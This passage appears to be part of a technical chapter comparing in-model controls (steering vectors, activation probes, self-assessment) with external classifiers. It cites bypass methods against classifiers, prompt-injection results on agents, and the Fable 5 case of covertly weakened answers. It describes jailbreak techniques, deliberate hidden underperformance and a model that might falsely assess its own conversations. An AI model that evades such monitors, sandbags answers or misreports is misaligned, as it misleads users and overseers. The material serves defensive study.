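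A developer can watch for this by measuring, on every new model, the range of strengths at which the vector has its intended effect and the text stays coherent. Suppose this range is 2 to 8 on one model and, measured the same way, 4 to 5 on the next. The vector still works, but the developer should have a replacement ready before the model after that.

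## Comparing in-model controls with external filters

If a steering vector stops working on a new model, the operator can still use an external filter, because the filter reads text rather than activations. Such filters are now standard for the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Steering is much rarer. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, maps five current safeguard practices, none of which is steering.

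A filter can block, log or reroute an answer but can't improve it. Steering vectors and control tokens can change an answer, but they don't show the operator that the request was harmful. Some newer controls use the model's own computation to make a filter's decisions, so in-model controls and external filters are no longer clearly separate.

### Reading the request and the answer together

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known filters, Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025. Developers start with a constitution, a list of what the main model may and may not help with. A language model writes training examples from this list, and the developers fine-tune smaller language models on them to act as classifiers. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it. On real traffic, the system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage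 points and computation by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways around this design. Some attackers broke up a harmful request so that the input classifier did not recognise it. Others got the model to answer in disguised language, which the output classifier could not interpret without seeing the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2%, to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The loss varied enough that attackers could probably find versions that weaken the model less.

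The researchers solved this with an exchange classifier, which checks each new part of the answer together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers. To reduce this, they added a classifier that needs less compute, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Frequent false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because it does not refuse anything by itself.

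If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $q$, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so reducing the second stage's compute would save little.

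### A probe as the first stage

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first classifier with a probe on the main model's activations. The main model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. On a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, which lowers the average computation in the formula from 0.43 to about 0.055, matching the eightfold reduction that the researchers report.

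The probe scores every token, so one odd token could block a harmless answer, a risk that red flag tokens share. To reduce it, the researchers averaged the probe's logits $z$ over 16 tokens during training. They also gave each position's loss a weight $w_t$ that depends on the average:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

The weights are necessary because each training label describes a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph correctly. Suppose the averaged logits at three positions in a harmful answer are −4, −2 and 3. The weights are then 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%, so the low scores near the start add little to the penalty. In a harmless answer, the same weighting heavily penalises any high score.

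When the probe passes on an exchange, the software combines its logit with the classifier's:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table compares the four systems. A vulnerability here means an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
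|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly uses less compute, but it is less certain that the probe makes it more secure. Testing found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, it would have found about 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be chance. The fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% also overstates the new design's effect, because the researchers' own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two-classifier one.

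Combining the probe with the small external classifier stopped more attacks than combining that classifier with another external one. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores were also less correlated with the small classifier's scores than the other classifier's were. The researchers set every detector in this comparison to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, so the probe's advantage did not come from refusing more of them. However, the probe raised more false alarms than the classifiers on harmless scientific requests, a difference that an average over ordinary chats can hide.

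### Two-stage screening in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic uses a similar design in Claude Fable 5, a public model released in June 2026, to prevent its use in cyberattacks. According to SC Media, the first stage screens the model's activations for signs of misuse, and a classifier makes the final decision on anything that stage flags. If the classifier finds a violation, Anthropic's apps reroute the request to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. The programming interface instead blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Rerouting makes a false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets an answer.

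In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) reports several attempts to break these safeguards. An automated attacker that could make 400 attempts at steering the conversation completed 5% of a set of cyber tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. In a public competition using Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes on individual tasks and no method that worked across most tasks. The probe in that competition had to be different because each model has its own activations.

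Testers at the UK AI Security Institute had more success. Within a few hours they got answers to single questions about offensive cyber work, and after about two more days they sometimes got the model to carry out several harmful steps. They had not reliably completed long tasks by the time of release. Anthropic later suspended Fable 5 for 19 days after researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). It restored the model on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use that method. The figure covers one known attack, so it does not measure how well the classifier stops new ones.

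Some of this protection comes from blocking harmless requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the prohibited uses, where it deliberately has the classifiers block some legitimate security work. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It can change the margin without retraining the main model, and made a similar change for biology in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related reroutings by about 85%, which suggests that most of the earlier ones were unnecessary.

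### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude check its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software adds a short instruction after each answer. Claude then writes whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

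A separate classifier would have to reread the whole conversation. Claude already has its earlier computation in memory, so it only needs to read the instruction and write a few tokens. This added less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method.

Self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't include any harm that both missed.

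A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for automatic blocking when few conversations are harmful. If 1,000 in a million are harmful, self-assessment would catch 780 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about one flag in 14 would be correct. The flags are more useful when the operator groups them by customer. A customer with 200 harmless conversations would get about two flags, so 40 flags in 200 conversations would be a good reason to investigate. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups flags by customer every night and traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to one customer.

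Self-assessment is also weak as a live defence. Using it to block answers lowered the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who sees a block can keep rewording the request until it gets through, whereas a check that runs in the background gives no such feedback.

To train the ability, Anthropic first had Claude Mythos Preview write example assessments for Claude to learn from. The training loss excluded the users' messages and Claude's answers so that Claude would not learn to imitate harmful conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments that had the right format and matched the correct category and priority. At the same false-positive rate, detection rose from about 16% in the smallest of four models to 96% in the largest. Removing all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data hardly reduced detection of those harms, so the model was not just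 matching familiar cases.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, identifies the main weakness of self-assessment, which red flag tokens share. The prompt that led the model to give a harmful answer may also distort its judgement of that answer. A model that had learned to deceive users could write a false assessment.

Self-assessment and probes run at different times. *AERIC* (2026) calls a monitor "same-pass" if its decision at each token uses only what the model has already computed while writing. A probe meets this definition, but self-assessment doesn't, because the model has to run again to write the assessment. Where or when a detector runs doesn't show how independent it is. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned their external classifiers from other Claude models, which may share some of the main model's blind spots. Their probe made partly different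 mistakes from those classifiers, even though it reads the main model's activations.

### CounterSteer against filters and written instructions

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compares steering with filters and prompts as ways to protect agents from prompt injection hidden in the output of their tools, such as web pages and emails. Russinovich works at Microsoft and designed the steering method, so the comparison is not independent.

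The steering vector comes from pairs of episodes in which a model either followed or resisted an injected instruction. Russinovich took the difference of means, then tested whether subtracting this direction reduced successful injections and adding it increased them. Both effects appeared in four of the five models. On the fifth, Gemma 4 31B, every injection in the test already succeeded, so adding the direction could not increase the success rate.

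One rejected direction separated attacks cleanly from other cases, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%. Like the probe direction in *Ghost Hunt*, it worked for detection but not for steering.

During use, the software subtracts the vector from every token of tool output while the model reads it:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{h - a\sigma d}{\lVert h - a\sigma d \rVert}$$

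Here $d$ is the unit-length direction, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along it. The rest of the formula restores the activation's original length. For instance, subtracting $(3, 0)$ from $(3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$, which the software rescales to $(0, 5)$. The software leaves the user's messages and the model's own text unchanged. It has to know which text came from a tool, but it does not have to detect the injection, so an attacker has no gate to evade.

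Across the five models, which had 8 to 106 billion parameters, the share of attacks that succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models kept 93% to 100% of their usual performance on harmless tasks. The next table compares the defences on two of the models. "Usefulness" is the number of harmless tasks completed, as a percentage of the number completed without a defence.

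| Defence | gpt-oss-20b: attacks that worked | gpt-oss-20b: usefulness | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks that worked | Llama 3.1 8B: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 10.0% | 100% |
| PromptGuard-2, a filter | 20.5% | 100% | 5.6% | 100% |
| DeBERTa, a filter | 3.4% | 47.2% | 4.4% | 92.3% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 1.1% | 58.2% | 0.6% | 92.3% |
| Written reminder | 27.3% | 88.7% | 10.0% | 100% |
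| Task repeated after the tool output | 31.6% | 88.2% | 0.6% | 73.3% |
| Markers around the tool output | 42.0% | 92.5% | 12.8% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 5.0% | 100% |

On gpt-oss-20b, CounterSteer beat the reminder and the repeated task on both measures. The filters are harder to rank. PromptGuard-2 did not harm ordinary work but let through more than twice as many attacks as CounterSteer. DeBERTa and PIGuard stopped more attacks, but their false alarms cut the agent's usefulness by about half.

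The filters did even worse at keeping the agent useful during an attack. They removed the whole message that contained an injection, including any information the user needed. Task performance under attack was 0.72 with CounterSteer, 0.55 with no defence, 0.31 with PromptGuard-2 and 0.11 with PIGuard.

PIGuard was the better choice on Llama 3.1 8B if security mattered most. It let through 0.6% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for CounterSteer, and reduced usefulness by only about 8%. The reduction was small partly because Llama could already complete only 13 to 15 of the 56 harmless tasks, so there were few successful tasks for false alarms to interrupt.

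Russinovich also used an automated attacker that rewrote each injection up to six times after seeing how the defended agent responded. CounterSteer reduced the attacker's success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. PromptGuard-2 gave almost no protection, and the written instructions failed too. PIGuard and DeBERTa resisted the attacks at least as well as CounterSteer, but with the same large loss of usefulness as before.

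CounterSteer was much less effective when an injection left the agent's action alone but changed a detail, such as the account that receives a payment. A search through 24 wordings found a successful injection in 13 of 18 cases, compared with all 18 without a defence. Fine-tuning the model with SecAlign reduced this to one case. Russinovich reports no results for the filters on this test. Probes could detect the model's decision as it wrote the altered detail, but not while it read the injection, and steering at the later point did not help.

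The vector also made the model worse at reasoning about the steered text. On gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points and instruction-following by 15.2 points when the questions appeared inside tool output. Two random vectors of the same length reduced usefulness on AgentDojo even more, so much of the damage probably comes from the vector's length.

These results don't show whether steering is better than filtering, because the defences had different false-alarm rates. Operators can raise the detection threshold on many filters, and PIGuard at a higher threshold might keep 90% of the agent's usefulness and still stop more attacks than CounterSteer. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors at equal refusal rates but did not include steering. A fair test would adjust every defence until each made the agent fail the same share of harmless tasks, then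 count the successful attacks. It should also include DefensiveTokens, which Russinovich did not test but names as the nearest alternative that leaves the weights unchanged.

### Updating, noticing failures and losing the weights

The table sets out how the controls differ in use.

| | Control token or steering vector | Warning token or probe | Self-assessment | External filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
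| What it can do | Change the answer | Trigger a block, log entry or reroute | Mostly log | Block, log or reroute |
| False alarms | Needless refusals or worse answers | Depend on the threshold | 1% at the published setting | Depend on the threshold |
| Added computation | Very little | Very little | Under 2% | 23.7% in 2025, far less behind a probe |
| Updating | New token or vector for each model | New training for each model | New training for each model | Replace the classifier only |
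| Record of its decisions | None | A score | A score and a reason | A score |
| Independence from the model's errors | Low | Partial | Low | Highest |
| If an attacker runs the model | Can be left out | Can be ignored | Can be left out | Absent |

Russinovich could fit a steering vector in one to two and a half hours, but testing took most of the effort. A new vector can affect the main model's mathematics, fluency and other abilities, so an operator has to test for those effects too. Changing a filter leaves these abilities the same, so the operator only has to test the filter for missed attacks and false alarms. Filters that include a probe lose part of this advantage, because the probe must be retrained whenever the main model changes.

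False alarms from a filter are comparatively easy to notice, because the software can record every block and users complain if they know about the safeguard. Users did not know about one of the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch. If a steering vector makes an answer slightly worse, the user and the operator may both fail to notice. Missed harm is harder to notice with any of these controls, since even a filter's log lists only what it caught. Self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, so a second detector that only logs can help audit the first.

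A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Training the model to refuse avoids this kind of gap because the refusals are built into the weights. Steering vectors can leave the same gap because each server has to apply them.

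When someone else runs the model, only safeguards trained into the weights remain, and further training can remove even those. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. In its system card, Anthropic accepts that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Neither filters nor steering would help if that happened, so protecting the weights is part of the same defence.

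An attacker who knows a model's weights is less dangerous than one who controls the running model. Russinovich gave an attacker the exact steering vector and its strength, and allowed them to optimise injections against the defended model, but only 2 of 52 attacks succeeded. The attacker could study a copy of the model but still had to attack an agent that ran on someone else's server with the vector applied.

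### Combining layers

A filter and a steering vector, like a filter and a warning token, work best together if they miss different requests. Suppose that a filter misses 5 of 100 harmful requests and steering alone misses 20. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{filter misses}) \times P(\text{steering misses} \mid \text{filter misses})$$

If their errors are independent, steering misses 20% of the five harmful requests that the filter misses, so only one gets through. If steering misses all five, they all get through and steering adds no protection. If it misses 60% of them, three get through.

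The separate miss rates, 5% and 20%, aren't enough to tell which of these cases applies, so the operator has to run the steered model on the requests that the filter missed. This takes a large test set, because 1,000 harmful requests would give only about 50 misses, too few to estimate a rate with a margin of error below 14 percentage points in the worst case. Even a good estimate covers only the attacks in the test. Real attackers will look for requests that defeat both layers, which makes the errors more dependent than they were in the test.

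Using both controls also combines their false alarms. If the filter blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and steering makes the model refuse 2%, the combined rate is between 2.0% and 2.1%. Adding steering to the filter therefore produces at least 20 times as many false alarms, which the operator should weigh against the few more harmful requests it catches.

Refusing a request only when both layers flag it would reduce false alarms but increase misses. If the layers err independently at the miss rates above, 24 of 100 harmful requests would get through, because a miss by either layer would be enough. A cascade has the same weakness if its first stage misses too many harmful requests, so Cunningham and colleagues let their probe send 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, although the whole system refuses only 0.05%.

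A second layer of defense adds the most protection when it fails for a different reason than the first. To catch altered payment details, Russinovich recommends software that checks whether each value came from the user or from a source the user named. This check doesn't depend on how the model interprets the injected text, so rewording the injection would not get around it. Russinovich did not test the check together with CounterSteer.

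Safety controls can also interfere with each other. A steering vector changes the activations that a probe reads at later layers, so the threshold of a probe trained on the unsteered model may no longer work. Steering may also produce answers unlike those in an output filter's training data. The operator should place the probe before the steered layers or retrain it with the vector on, then measure the whole system's misses and false alarms again.

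## Deciding what users are told: the Fable 5 case

A steering vector can make an answer worse without the user knowing. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would treat some requests this way, then apologised and dropped the plan within two days.

### What Anthropic announced and then changed

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with filters for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's outputs). In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it would tell users whenever one of these filters passed a request to Claude Opus 4.8. The post did not mention a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described in the model's 319-page system card. This safeguard covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building training pipelines and the computing infrastructure behind them, or designing specialised chips.

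Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, had copied the original. In it, the company wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not switch to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make the answers less effective through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weight changes, like the LoRA module that restored the red flag token.

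Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations received all the interventions and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would alter at least 30% of their requests. Companies that train models probably send far more traffic than that, but even at ten times the average, the share would be at least 3%.

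Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's apology on June 10: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. In the revised card of June 11, it describes a replacement classifier that openly reroutes or blocks requests, as the cyber filters do.

### What the announcement left open

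Anthropic introduced its list of methods with "such as" and did not say which method it used on which request, so steering vectors may have caused most of the decline in answer quality or none of it. The revised card refers to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which fits all three methods. Anthropic also did not say in the original passage how much worse the answers would be. The episode is evidence that a leading company was prepared to use steering to limit a model in public use, but not that steering did this well.

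Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the card and had ruled out a switch to another model, but some news reports described it differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests, and that the documentation had not disclosed it. The difference matters to anyone who relied on the answers, because Opus 4.8 has published test scores, whereas outsiders could not select and test the weakened version of Fable 5.

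Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage", but Anthropic had written that Claude would still respond helpfully. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's newsletter review of the card, mentions many confident claims on social media that the true rate must have been far above 0.03%. Users could not check either the company's estimate or these claims, because they could not tell when the safeguard had been applied.

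### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic's reasons for restricting this work were different from its reasons for hiding the restriction. In the card, it said it worried about speeding up other developers, whose systems might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their AI, for example by optimising their chips.

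At least one objection to the restriction applies whether or not users are told about it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while denying others the same use, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for keeping the safeguard secret. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly, and Anthropic said this allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. As thezvi explains, a visible safeguard needs a broader classifier to catch reworded requests, and that classifier also catches more harmless ones. Anthropic warned that the visible version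 would produce more false positives at first.

An invented example shows how much secrecy might slow an attacker down. Suppose Fable 5 normally completes a coding task 80% of the time and a hidden safeguard lowers this to 60%. If the safeguard were visible, an attacker could tell from one request whether a particular wording triggered it. With the hidden version, an attacker comparing two wordings would need about 80 attempts at each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An honest customer who suspected a weakened answer would need just as many. A safeguard that lowered the success rate further would give more protection, but both the attacker and the customer could detect it more easily.

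Charging for blocked requests, like secrecy, can discourage probing. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, the company now charges for requests that this classifier blocks before any output. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a thousand blocked requests of 10,000 tokens each would cost $100. That would do little to deter a well-funded laboratory, and customers also pay for false alarms.

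### The case against silent changes

Users can't contest a decision they don't know about, and without their complaints the safeguard is harder to improve. A user who gets a slightly worse answer may blame the model or their own prompt instead of reporting a mistake. A low number of reported false positives therefore doesn't show that a hidden safeguard has few of them.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that he could not trust Fable 5 in his own field and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier as it had for biology. A researcher might abandon a good training method because Fable 5 had written deliberately weak code for it. The safeguard could also distort evaluations. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering tasks, includes designing new training optimizers. If the launch version had scored low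 on such a task, an outside tester could not have told whether the cause was the model's ability or the safeguard.

People whom the safeguard never affects may also doubt their answers. In thezvi's view, a visible downgrade in 0.3% of cases would do less harm than a hidden change in 0.03%, if the hidden change made people worry about 3% of their queries. Those figures are illustrative, but the reasoning holds for any hidden control, because customers can't rule out that it caused an odd answer.

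Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises a conflict between the safeguard and Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants the model to behave. Under this constitution, which is separate from the ones behind Anthropic's classifiers, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is failing to, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming. A defender of the safeguard could reply that the constitution governs what the model chooses to do, and here Anthropic's software would have weakened the model from outside. Anthropic had also disclosed the policy in general terms. But the user would still have received a deliberately weakened answer with no indication of it, which the rule is meant to prevent.

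Forethought, a research organisation, therefore proposes that developers publish "system specs" covering the model and everything that runs around it, or extend their existing specifications to cover both. It also wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that depend on the request, and to disclose other interventions prominently. It worries more about what another company could do with the same technique. Software could make a model less honest on one sensitive question, or only with members of one political party, and governments could press companies to add such changes. These changes are quick to add or remove, and harder to discover than a change to the goals of training.

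In partial defence of Anthropic, thezvi points out that ordinary training also suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, so every AI company does this. That is a fair objection to demands for complete transparency, but a runtime control is easier to disclose than the effects of training because the operator's software controls when it is applied and can record each use.

### What the prototypes did to the model

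In the card's section on model welfare, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures that led to apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. The company then monitored the model's text and used probes on its activations. By these measures, the launched version of the safeguard caused no more apparent distress than running the model without it.

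Anthropic also interviewed Claude models after giving them internal documents about the plan. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. The model prefers the visible fallback to the original version but still has some concerns about it.

It is uncertain how much weight to give these preferences. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asks the company to check them against its internal states. The reasoning failures matter even to someone who doubts that a model can be distressed. Anthropic wanted to limit one kind of expertise, but its prototypes disrupted the model's reasoning more generally. Operators should expect similar side effects from any control that weakens a skill, as well as the lost refusals that steering can cause.

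### Choices for an operator

Anthropic's current arrangements for Fable 5 are a useful starting point for deploying an in-model control, though steering needs some additions.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a switch happens, the app shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The checks that trigger a switch also cover files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed may cause one. A notice that mentions this saves users from rewording an innocent question. For a steering vector, the notice could state that the operator has limited answers on a subject, without revealing the gate's score or threshold.

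Developers need a reason code that their programs can read, as well as a written message. For this safeguard, the programming interface returns the category "frontier_llm", and Anthropic tells developers that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. The code also helps distinguish a block by a classifier from a refusal by the model itself, since Anthropic notes that both appear as a "refusal". Without that distinction, a customer can't tell whether to reword the request, switch models or report a mistake.

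The log has to cover every affected answer, including those after the first block. When a customer has set up automatic fallback, the software can send later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These answers lack the marker that shows a switch, but the response still includes the model's name and the usage record lists the fallback. A steered answer would carry the original model's name, which would not reveal the intervention. The operator should record the vector's version, layers and strength, and the gate's decision, for each answer. If the vector later proves faulty, the operator can use this record to identify which customers to tell.

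An appeal route has to cover individual answers. Anthropic invites users to report mistaken blocks through its apps and told API customers to use an appeal form. But its help page on appeals covers banned accounts, organisations on hold and warnings, not single flagged requests. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic recorded 398,000 appeals against account bans and 42,000 overturned decisions, or a little over 10%. Bans are a different kind of decision, but the figures show that review can correct a large number of mistakes.

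Published test scores should come from the system that customers use. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding through a command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts, which is a likely reason it scored lower than Mythos 5. An operator who steers a model should publish the same comparison, with the vector on and off, and state how often the gate switched it on during the test.

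Finally, the operator needs a way to turn off the control itself, separate from any user setting for model switching. Fable 5's users can turn off automatic switching, but the safeguard stays on, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Turning off a steering vector can be as simple as setting its strength to zero, while turning off a separate set of weight changes means detaching them. Only authorised staff and approved customers should be able to use the switch, and the software should record each use. If a vector starts to cause reasoning failures, staff can then remove it at once and send the affected requests to a visible fallback while they look for the cause.
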